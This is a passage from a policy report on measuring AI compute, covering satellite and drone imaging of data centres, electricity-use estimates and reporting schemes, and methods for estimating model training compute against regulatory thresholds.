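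The satellite operator SatVu (2025) has released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat often reveals the start of operations days or weeks before a public announcement. That is plausible, but SatVu sells the images, and one image of a bitcoin mine doesn't show how accurately thermal imaging could measure the workload of an AI data center.

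Thermal cameras on drones get much closer. The energy-data company SynMax reports in its *Vulcan Weekly Research* that it used them to confirm that the first two units at Abilene were running while the next two were under construction. In December 2025, SynMax also photographed two Microsoft units in Virginia. An industry database had listed them as starting up on November 28, but builders were still at work there on December 16. Drones need permission to use a country's airspace, so they would be little use for inspecting a site in a country that refused it.

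Air pollution can also reveal activity. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas power plant that serves Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures pollution over the United States every hour. A single reading was too noisy, so they averaged two weeks of readings at a time, rotating each one so the wind always blew in the same direction. They then subtracted the surrounding city's own pollution.

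They calibrated the method on seven power plants with known emissions, where its results were too low by a factor of about 1.8. After correcting for this, they detected the Colossus 2 plant from December 2025 onward. After February 2026, it emitted an average of 870 ± 165 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour, about 19 times what they would expect from the 41 permanent turbines in its permit. SpaceX was still relying on temporary turbines, and only 14 of the 69 on site in late July had the equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides.

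This is independent evidence that the plant was running and that its output was rising. It is much less useful for estimating computing capacity, because emissions depend on the pollution controls as well as the power generated. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the turbines without controls emit 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, but they divide emissions by installed capacity, as if those turbines ran at full power. Using that figure to calculate the plant's power output would therefore be circular. If SpaceX had kept emissions to the level expected from the permit, TEMPO couldn't have detected the plant.

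### What the dataset misses

The first 13 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity. By December 3, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the missing share could be as small as 21% or as large as 70%.

Part of this gap exists because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that many data centers under 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity. Smaller sites attract less news coverage and may occupy part of an ordinary commercial building.

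Amazon's standard buildings, large or small, are hard to size from satellite images because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and sizes the buildings from other evidence. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

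Floor area is one alternative that doesn't require visible fans. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses it to predict power capacity where no direct figure is available, after checking aerial images to confirm that each address belongs to a plausible building. But an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus, and a room full of AI servers can use far more power than a room of the same size full of ordinary ones.

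Permits are missing from online records in many places, even in the United States. At Horinger, the researchers used a local government announcement to estimate when one building would open. They estimated the number of chips in another by multiplying its reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider area. That is a reasonable guess, but one building could easily be much fuller or emptier than average.

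Even a good estimate of a data center's size doesn't show who uses it. Many entries in the dataset mark the owner or user as "speculative", including Google DeepMind's use of Omaha. The tenant also matters for estimating capacity, because different companies buy different chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner and user of the chips at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, and in the same revision cut the site's projected capacity from about 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million. Tenants can also change their plans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

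### Can a large data center stay hidden?

When Epoch AI launched the dataset, it argued that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that a large data center needs. This is convincing for the very largest sites. Abilene has eight buildings surrounded by cooling equipment, its own gas power plant, and a 1 GW substation. A government with regular satellite coverage would be very unlikely to overlook a similar site.

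Most of the sites in the dataset belong to companies that made little effort to hide them, and many had announced the projects, so the dataset is weaker evidence that hidden sites can be found. Its low coverage doesn't prove that concealment is easy either, since a small research group has had only about a year to look.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites start to miss data centers at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A site that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but typically needs large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings so small. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container.

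Koopmanschap and Barten's main test of the 10 MW figure is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. They caution that their figure depends on a single analysis. Finding data centers across a whole country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture, because a search would cover so many buildings that even a low rate of false alarms would leave inspectors with many to check. This may be why the imagery analyst is more pessimistic about finding sites from scratch.

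They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who wanted to hide it could put the substation and some of the cooling equipment indoors, or build beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. They conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if owners take such steps, although hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult.

A site with 100,000 H100e would be large enough to matter, since the leading data centers had about that much capacity in mid-2024. At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, it could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about a day and a half. A site of that capacity also needs less electricity with each new generation of chips. If the 2028 projection for Omaha is right, a 10 MW site with the same chips as Omaha would hold about 50,000 H100e, five times what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for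 that much power.

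## Electricity data: what power use says about AI computing

Even a hidden data center needs electricity, and utilities already meter electricity for billing. Researchers can use data on chips to estimate how much electricity AI needs, or use electricity records to try to work out how many chips a site has. The main national and global estimates of AI's electricity use start from chips, so they are of limited use for checking chip counts.

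### From chips to electricity

The most detailed public calculation for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, add up the servers shipped in recent years and remove those that have reached the end of an assumed lifetime, which is five years for servers with AI chips. They then calculate:

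average power per server = (power when busy × share of time busy) + (power when idle × share of time idle)

electricity per year = number of servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

PUE here is based on electricity use over the whole year, not on peak power. The full model also includes storage and networking equipment.

The laboratory uses "utilization" to mean the share of time that servers are busy, but a chip can be busy all day and still run at 40% of its peak speed. Smith and colleagues assume that AI training servers are busy 80% of the time, but that utilization for inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030. Companies install enough inference servers for the busiest hours, so many sit idle the rest of the time.

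Suppose a server is rated at 10 kilowatts and draws 8 when busy and 2 when idle. If it were busy 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in inference, it would average 6.8 kilowatts in training and 3.2 in inference. The same machine could therefore use more than twice as much electricity in training as in inference.

The evidence for these assumptions is thin. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, put the busy share for inference at 40%. The laboratory lowered it after talking to industry experts, but had no measurements to confirm the new figure. It based its idle power assumption, 20% of a server's rated power, on measurements, but some experts said idle power could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to answer quickly. Raising both inference assumptions to 30% increases the estimate for 2030 from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) with the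 same number of servers.

The estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, which would be 11.8%, and combining the uncertainties gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

Smith and colleagues separate AI from other computing by counting servers with AI chips, plus some that have only ordinary processors but that manufacturers configure for AI. Their shipment figures come from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. Omdia also supplied the split between training and inference, which puts training at about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and 20% in 2030. None of these figures come from electricity meter readings.

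The shipment figures also have problems. IDC counts just over seven million AI chips shipped in 2024, of which 73%, or about 5.1 million, were GPUs. It says most of these GPUs were H100s and H200s, with smaller shares of Blackwell and AMD chips. But Nvidia had sold only about 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, so IDC's figure must either include many weaker GPUs or be too high. Smith and colleagues had only global totals for custom chips such as TPUs and assumed that every chip went to the United States.

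Revisions to the shipment data also change the electricity estimates for past years. The laboratory's new figures for recent years are slightly lower than its old ones, mainly because of lower GPU shipments and the new inference assumptions. An overcount of chips would therefore make the electricity estimate too high.

### National and global estimates

The main global estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. Its *Energy demand from AI* uses server shipments as the key input and separates servers with AI chips from conventional ones. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which has the IEA's latest figures, estimates that all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and projects about 950 TWh in 2030. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates a lower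 total for 2025 but expects faster growth.

| Estimate | Area | Recent use | Use in 2030 | What it counts as AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh | Servers with AI chips, plus some without |
| IEA | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | AI-focused data centers |
| Gartner | World | 447 TWh (2025) | Over 1,200 TWh | AI-optimized servers, without cooling |

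Estimates of AI's electricity use depend heavily on how AI is defined (see the last column). Gartner puts AI servers at 95 TWh in 2025, about a fifth of its total. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects that electricity use will triple at AI-optimized data centers by 2030 and grow by 40% at conventional ones. Those growth rates match the IEA's projected rise in the total from 485 to 950 TWh only if the AI-optimized sites used about 170 TWh in 2025.

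Most of the gap between 95 and 170 TWh is probably due to cooling. Gartner lists 159 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure separately, and allocating that in proportion to server electricity use would bring its AI figure to about 147 TWh. The two estimates still don't cover the same machines, because AI-focused data centers also contain some ordinary servers and conventional ones may contain AI chips.

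For the United States, the IEA's 2025 projections imply about 185 TWh in 2024, close to the Berkeley figure. They give about 430 TWh for 2030, while Smith and colleagues' figure is about 50% higher. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future chip shipments. If they are right about the United States and the IEA is right about the world, the US share of data center electricity would rise from 46% in 2024 to 68% in 2030. That's possible, but it seems more likely that one of the forecasts is wrong.

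### What grid records leave out

Utilities and grid operators measure power use rather than model it, but they publish little about individual data centers. A load forecast usually covers a whole region. Smith and colleagues compared their estimate with a national forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, and had to assume that data centers were counted the same way in both.

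Filings and announcements can be more specific. Epoch AI has used a 2024 report from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, because many of the new loads it covers were large data centers. But utilities generally treat a customer's consumption as confidential and often leave the names of large customers out of their public filings. According to the IEA, open electricity data policies cover only 10% of global consumption.

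Connection requests show where developers want power, but adding them up greatly exaggerates future demand. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Many of these data centers will never open. A developer that hasn't chosen a site can also ask several utilities to supply the same project, and outsiders may not be able to identify the duplicates if the applicant's name is secret.

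Data centers that open use less power than the connection capacity they request, because operators want a margin for failures and maintenance and fill the buildings with servers gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, though they say the figure isn't well documented. Their estimate of 649 TWh for 2030 is equivalent to an average load of 74 GW, which would need 148 GW of connection capacity at that rate. Treating connection capacity as load would therefore double the estimate of electricity use.

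The same problem affects figures for data centers already in operation. Aaj TV's *EU plans energy standards for data centres*, a Reuters report, puts the European Union's capacity at 12 GW in 2025. Data centers with that capacity would use about 105 TWh if they ran at full power all year. The IEA's projections imply that all of Europe, including countries outside the EU, used only about 65 TWh in 2024.

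On-site gas turbines cause underestimates instead, since a grid operator may not record electricity that never crosses its network. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centers, although most are only proposals. Using satellite images, the IEA found that construction had started on about a fifth of the projects, and it expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030.

Turbine capacity is a poor substitute for metered data on a data center's power use. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand. A data center with 150 MW of on-site turbines might therefore need only 88 to 115 MW.

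More frequent power readings could help distinguish AI from other computing. The IEA reports that the server load at AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A utility with fast enough meters might recognize this pattern, but it disappears in monthly and annual totals.

### The US surveys

The US government is only beginning to collect this information. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) announced three pilot studies. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It planned to ask each company for details of at least one site, including its energy sources, electricity consumption and servers. The agency used web surveys in the two states and interviews around the capital.

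In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA explained that responses to the pilots are voluntary because it is running them under a general approval for information collection that requires this. The announcements don't give a response rate or any results. Even if every company replied, data on one site each would not be enough to estimate a region's total, because a company could choose a small or unusually efficient site.

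Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) reported that the agency would finish the pilots by September 30 and then carry out a mandatory survey. That survey must first go through public notice and comment. The agency has reason to be careful. Kearney reported that the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024, but stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive.

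### The EU reporting scheme

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power demand to report to a European database every year. They must provide their total energy consumption, PUE, water use, renewable energy and reuse of waste heat, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a report from the EU technology agency eu-LISA. None of these indicators separates AI from other computing.

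Operators must also report the capacity of their computing equipment, but only for equipment installed after June 6, 2024, according to the data center association EUDCA. The operator of a site full of H100s installed in 2023 could therefore report the site's electricity use without reporting the capacity of those chips.

Most operators haven't complied with the EU's reporting rules. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that only about 770 data centers, 36% of those eligible, had reported, and that the European Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. If that means 80% of reports, usable data cover about 29% of eligible sites. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that some countries submitted nothing in the first round. Some sites reported that their computing equipment used more electricity than the whole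 facility.

Worries about confidentiality also compromised the next round of reports, for 2024, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (September 2026).

The European Commission publishes only aggregated figures on an online dashboard, and its rules require it and national governments to keep all information about individual data centers confidential. Schmidt and Joyner traced this requirement to nearly identical proposals from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. The Commission reportedly feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their data, although about two-thirds of them already weren't reporting.

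Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules. *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers* (Pollet, 2026) reported in May that lawmakers wanted the Commission to remove the clause. After the Commission objected to an earlier request on confidentiality grounds, Papaevangelou asked it for site-level data without names.

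A draft EU regulation would make some site-level information public. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes labels that would grade each data center from A to G on its power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water efficiency, starting in August 2027. DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the draft would exempt the information on the labels from the confidentiality clause. In July, the draft still needed approval from member states and the European Parliament.

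However, the labels would do little for compute governance. PUE is a ratio, so a 1 MW site and a 100 MW site can have the same grade. Someone who knew a site's total electricity use could work out the share that went to computing, but that total would still be secret under the confidentiality clause.

### What one site's load would show

Suppose a future survey published site-level figures showing that one building at OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas used 526 million kilowatt-hours in a year. Its average power use would be 60 MW and, with a PUE of 1.2, the computing equipment would account for 50 MW of that.

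If the chips are recent Nvidia Blackwells, each one accounts for up to about 2,200 watts, including its share of the servers and network. Equipment can't average more than its maximum, so a building that averages 50 MW must have at least about 23,000 chips. The upper limit depends on how much power the equipment draws when idle. If that is 20% of its maximum, a building with 114,000 chips could use 50 MW while idle.

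The training and inference averages from the 10-kilowatt server narrow this range. If the building did only training, it would have about 33,000 chips and 74 MW of IT power; if it did only inference, about 71,000 chips and 156 MW. According to Oracle's disclosures, the real figure is 103 MW per building, enough for about 47,000 chips. With the electricity figure alone, the number of chips would be uncertain by a factor of two. The amount of computing work would be almost as uncertain, because the inference building would do only about half as much as the training building with the same electricity.

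An outsider who didn't know the type of chip would have a much wider range of estimates. By Epoch AI's estimates, 100 MW of IT power supports about 51,000 H100e with the older chips in Google's first Omaha building, but about 140,000 with TPUv7s. If the outsider also didn't know how heavily the chips were used, the same electricity use could imply anything from 37,000 to 219,000 H100e. Abilene also has its own gas plant, so a figure that covered only grid power could make all of these estimates too low.

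The record would still be useful for checking what an owner had declared. If the owner claimed to have only ten thousand Blackwells, which would need at most 22 MW, an inspector could ask what was using the other 28 MW.

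## Model documentation: how much compute went into training

Researchers can't work out a particular model's training compute from electricity use, so they mostly rely on what developers publish, such as the model's size, the amount of training data and the chips used. Two standard formulas turn these details into an estimate. Their results agree well when a developer publishes enough to use both, but the developers of the largest models now rarely publish enough to use either.

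### Two formulas and a worked example

The first formula counts the calculations that training requires:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time.

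Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula requires the number of active parameters. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates that Trinity Large took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. That is well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Using the model's total of 400 billion parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the threshold.

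The second formula starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed per chip and utilization.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The Stack reported that Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives:

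6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

For the second formula, Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time, equivalent to about 80 days on 16,000 chips. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 35% utilization, this gives:

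30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 35% is the utilization that makes the two formulas agree. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model, lists training speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38% to 43% of the peak. Applying those speeds to all the chip-hours gives 4.2 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This range is probably a little too high, since chip-hours can include time when the run was stopped or slowed.

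The first formula also gives a slightly low estimate because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the figure in Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the same model is about 9% higher than the formula's, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. Using Nvidia's figure, the whole run took about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

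All of these estimates are well above 10^25 FLOP and well below 10^26, the other common threshold. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would reach the same conclusion by assuming 30% to 50% utilization, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* calls typical for large training runs. But the model card also gives a total of 39.3 million chip-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and using that total for the largest model would make the estimate 27% too high.

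### Filling in missing details

The main public collection of such estimates is Epoch AI's AI Models database, which covers over 3,700 models from 1950 onward, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers the first formula, because the second usually requires a guess about utilization.

Researchers fill in missing details from similar models. OpenAI reported training ImageGPT, an early image model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, but it gave neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and, because a large company was training the model in 2020, 16-bit numbers. These assumptions give an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model on one chip for one week, but the compute estimate is still uncertain by a factor of four because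 the number format and how the chip was used are unknown.

For many recent closed models, which people can use but whose parameters are unpublished, too few details are available to apply either formula. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each benchmark (a standard test), it uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve of how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an analysis of Chinese AI.

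To test the method, the researchers hid the known training compute of some models and tried to estimate it. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the errors would have mattered to a regulator because they placed models above the European Union's threshold when their actual compute was below it. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25.

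The method also becomes less accurate over time, because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. A curve based on older models will therefore tend to overestimate the training compute of newer ones. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which do better on tests partly because they use more compute while answering. For this reason, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

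The list shows how different the evidence behind two similar numbers can be.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Epoch AI's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports of chips and training time | Low-precision |
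| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments on its cost | Low-precision |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available chips, statements by xAI and Elon Musk | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| o3 | None | Likely base model, OpenAI's resources | Speculative |

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds.

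Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because Epoch AI assumed that it took at least as much training compute as its predecessor, Inflection-2, which took 10^25 FLOP. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, so Epoch AI entered 10^25 FLOP for it too.

The full database uses three confidence grades, each meant as a 90% interval. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The grades are broad, so the figures for a well-documented model such as Llama 3.1 405B can be much more certain than its grade implies. The grade also reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so a poor grade doesn't always mean the compute estimate is poor.

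For closed models, the wide grades are more realistic, but they make the estimates hard to use. Taken literally, the Speculative grade would mean that training Claude Opus 4 took between 4.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's notes on the model give a much narrower range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but it is still unclear whether the model passed 10^26 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reused models

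Both formulas work best when a developer trains a new model once on a fixed set of text. Developing recent models involves several other kinds of computing, and it isn't always obvious which of them to count.

In reinforcement learning, a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates while attempting a task, and learning from that token takes about 6 more. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model learns from. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, the total is about 14. A formula that counts only 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token would miss more than half of that, even if the developer disclosed how many tokens the model learned from. An outsider using this formula with only the number of tokens in the original training data would miss the compute for reinforcement learning entirely.

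The hardware formula counts the attempts as long as the chip-hours include them, but utilization tends to be lower in reinforcement learning. If actual utilization is 10%, an outsider who assumes 30% will overestimate FLOP by a factor of three.

Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, can cost more to make than to use. Suppose a developer has a model with 405 billion parameters write a trillion tokens, and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them:

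- Writing the tokens takes 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training on them takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The first formula counts only the compute used to train the small model, although making the training data took about 17 times as much. Leaving out that compute greatly understates what it took to build the model from scratch, though there is a case for doing so, since a developer could use the same data to train many models.

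Developers also build new models on old ones. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. Epoch AI includes the earlier model's compute in the new model's total and also records the further training separately, in a column for post-training compute in DataHub's March 2026 copy of the database. This rule makes sense for a single model, but adding the totals for R1 and V3 would count V3's training twice.

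Outsiders often don't know whether a developer built a closed model from an earlier one, or which one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count 19 notable OpenAI models from 2025, but these could have come from far fewer than 19 separate runs. Even an exact compute total for every released model would leave out experiments and abandoned runs, which seem to take most of the R&D budget.

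### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products can be built on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each developer's flagship model against 100 indicators and give a point for each one it satisfies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

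Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without these four companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

But there is other evidence that companies have become less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its model took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In 2025 it didn't disclose a figure, although it had the third-highest overall score.

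Nine of the indicators are about compute. They ask for:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the compute used including R&D
- the length of the final run
- the type and amount of hardware
- the company that provided the hardware
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the developer divides compute among its teams

The average company satisfied 26% of these. IBM and the business software company Writer satisfied all nine, and DeepSeek satisfied four. AI21 Labs and Meta satisfied two each, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI one each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none.

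Even the 26% overstates how much companies disclosed. Every company that scored any points got one for naming its hardware provider, which is easy for a company like Google that uses its own data centers. Without that indicator, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned 5 of a possible 88 points. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final runs.

Those two companies show what a developer can publish. IBM even reported that $2 million of the $10 million total cost of Granite 3 8B went to the final pretraining run (the main stage of training, on general text). But an 8-billion-parameter model is of little interest to a regulator looking for the largest training runs. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that probably used the most.

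A low score on compute doesn't always prevent an estimate. Alibaba satisfied only one of the nine indicators, but anyone can count the parameters of the models it releases openly, and it publishes how much data it used. That was enough for *UberWeb* to estimate that Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek and Meta also disclosed the size of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't, and according to Stanford HAI they have also stopped disclosing parameter counts and training time for several of their largest models.

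Stanford HAI writes that training compute has continued to rise and "can be estimated independently", but this estimation works only up to a point, because both formulas need details that these developers withhold. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the comparison between US and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated for recent years, because the US developers haven't reported their compute.

Open models often come with little information about hardware. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used software to search each model's description, code and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training. The software found none for at least 40% of the models, and found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581, or about 41%.

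The software may have missed some disclosures. It didn't look for chips from Cerebras or SambaNova, and according to the paper, some information about Chinese models appears only in Chinese-language announcements. The software could also have mistaken other text for disclosures. It treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, but instructions for running a model on Nvidia chips might mention CUDA even if the developer trained the model on other chips.

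The hardware formula requires the number of chips and the training time as well as the type of chip. Researchers can often do without these details for open models, because the first formula doesn't use them. Missing hardware details matter more for research on export controls. Ríos and colleagues found that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) was the only prominent developer whose training documents disclosed the use of Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports say that DeepSeek has trained on them too. A researcher who relied on model documentation would therefore probably underestimate how much Chinese developers use Huawei's chips.

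### Counting models above a threshold

A regulator that sets a compute threshold needs to know how many models it will cover. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models that its researchers believe took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and they couldn't rule out another 22. The number of publicly known models that reached 10^25 FLOP could therefore have been anywhere from about 33 to 55, or lower if some of the 33 don't belong on the list.

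Only nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have high-precision compute estimates, and none of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included OpenAI's video model Sora, for example, because it seemed better than a Meta model that was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had plenty of chips. That inference is reasonable, but it would be weak grounds for imposing legal duties on a developer.

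Two studies forecast how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute used in the largest training run from trends in spending, chips and training time. It assumes that the compute used for other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as it has been since 2010. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the total compute available for AI. It assumes that 40% of this will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divides that share among models of different sizes.

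| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | 10 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | Over 200 | 60–500 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's ranges come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario, while Kumar and Manning's are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's central forecast reaches 80 models above 10^26 in 2028, close to Kumar and Manning's. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kumar and Manning's 40% share also looks high, given later evidence that final training runs use less than half of even the R&D budget. If their total is right, a lower share would mean fewer or smaller models.

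The first date for checking Epoch AI's forecast has passed, but public data can't show whether the forecast was right. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list still had the same 33 models, none newer than mid-2025, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning also counted two such models in April 2025, but they can't have been the same two, because Claude Opus 4 came out in May. Their other model besides Grok-3 may have been GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's list now puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of five, training could have taken anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

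Some evidence suggests that the forecasts were too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of using roughly 100 times as much compute for each generation as for the one before. Continuing the trend would have required 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Stanford HAI also counted 95 notable models in 2025, down from 98 in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's central forecast assumed that the number with compute estimates would grow by 18% a year. But the 2025 count may rise as Epoch AI adds models it missed.

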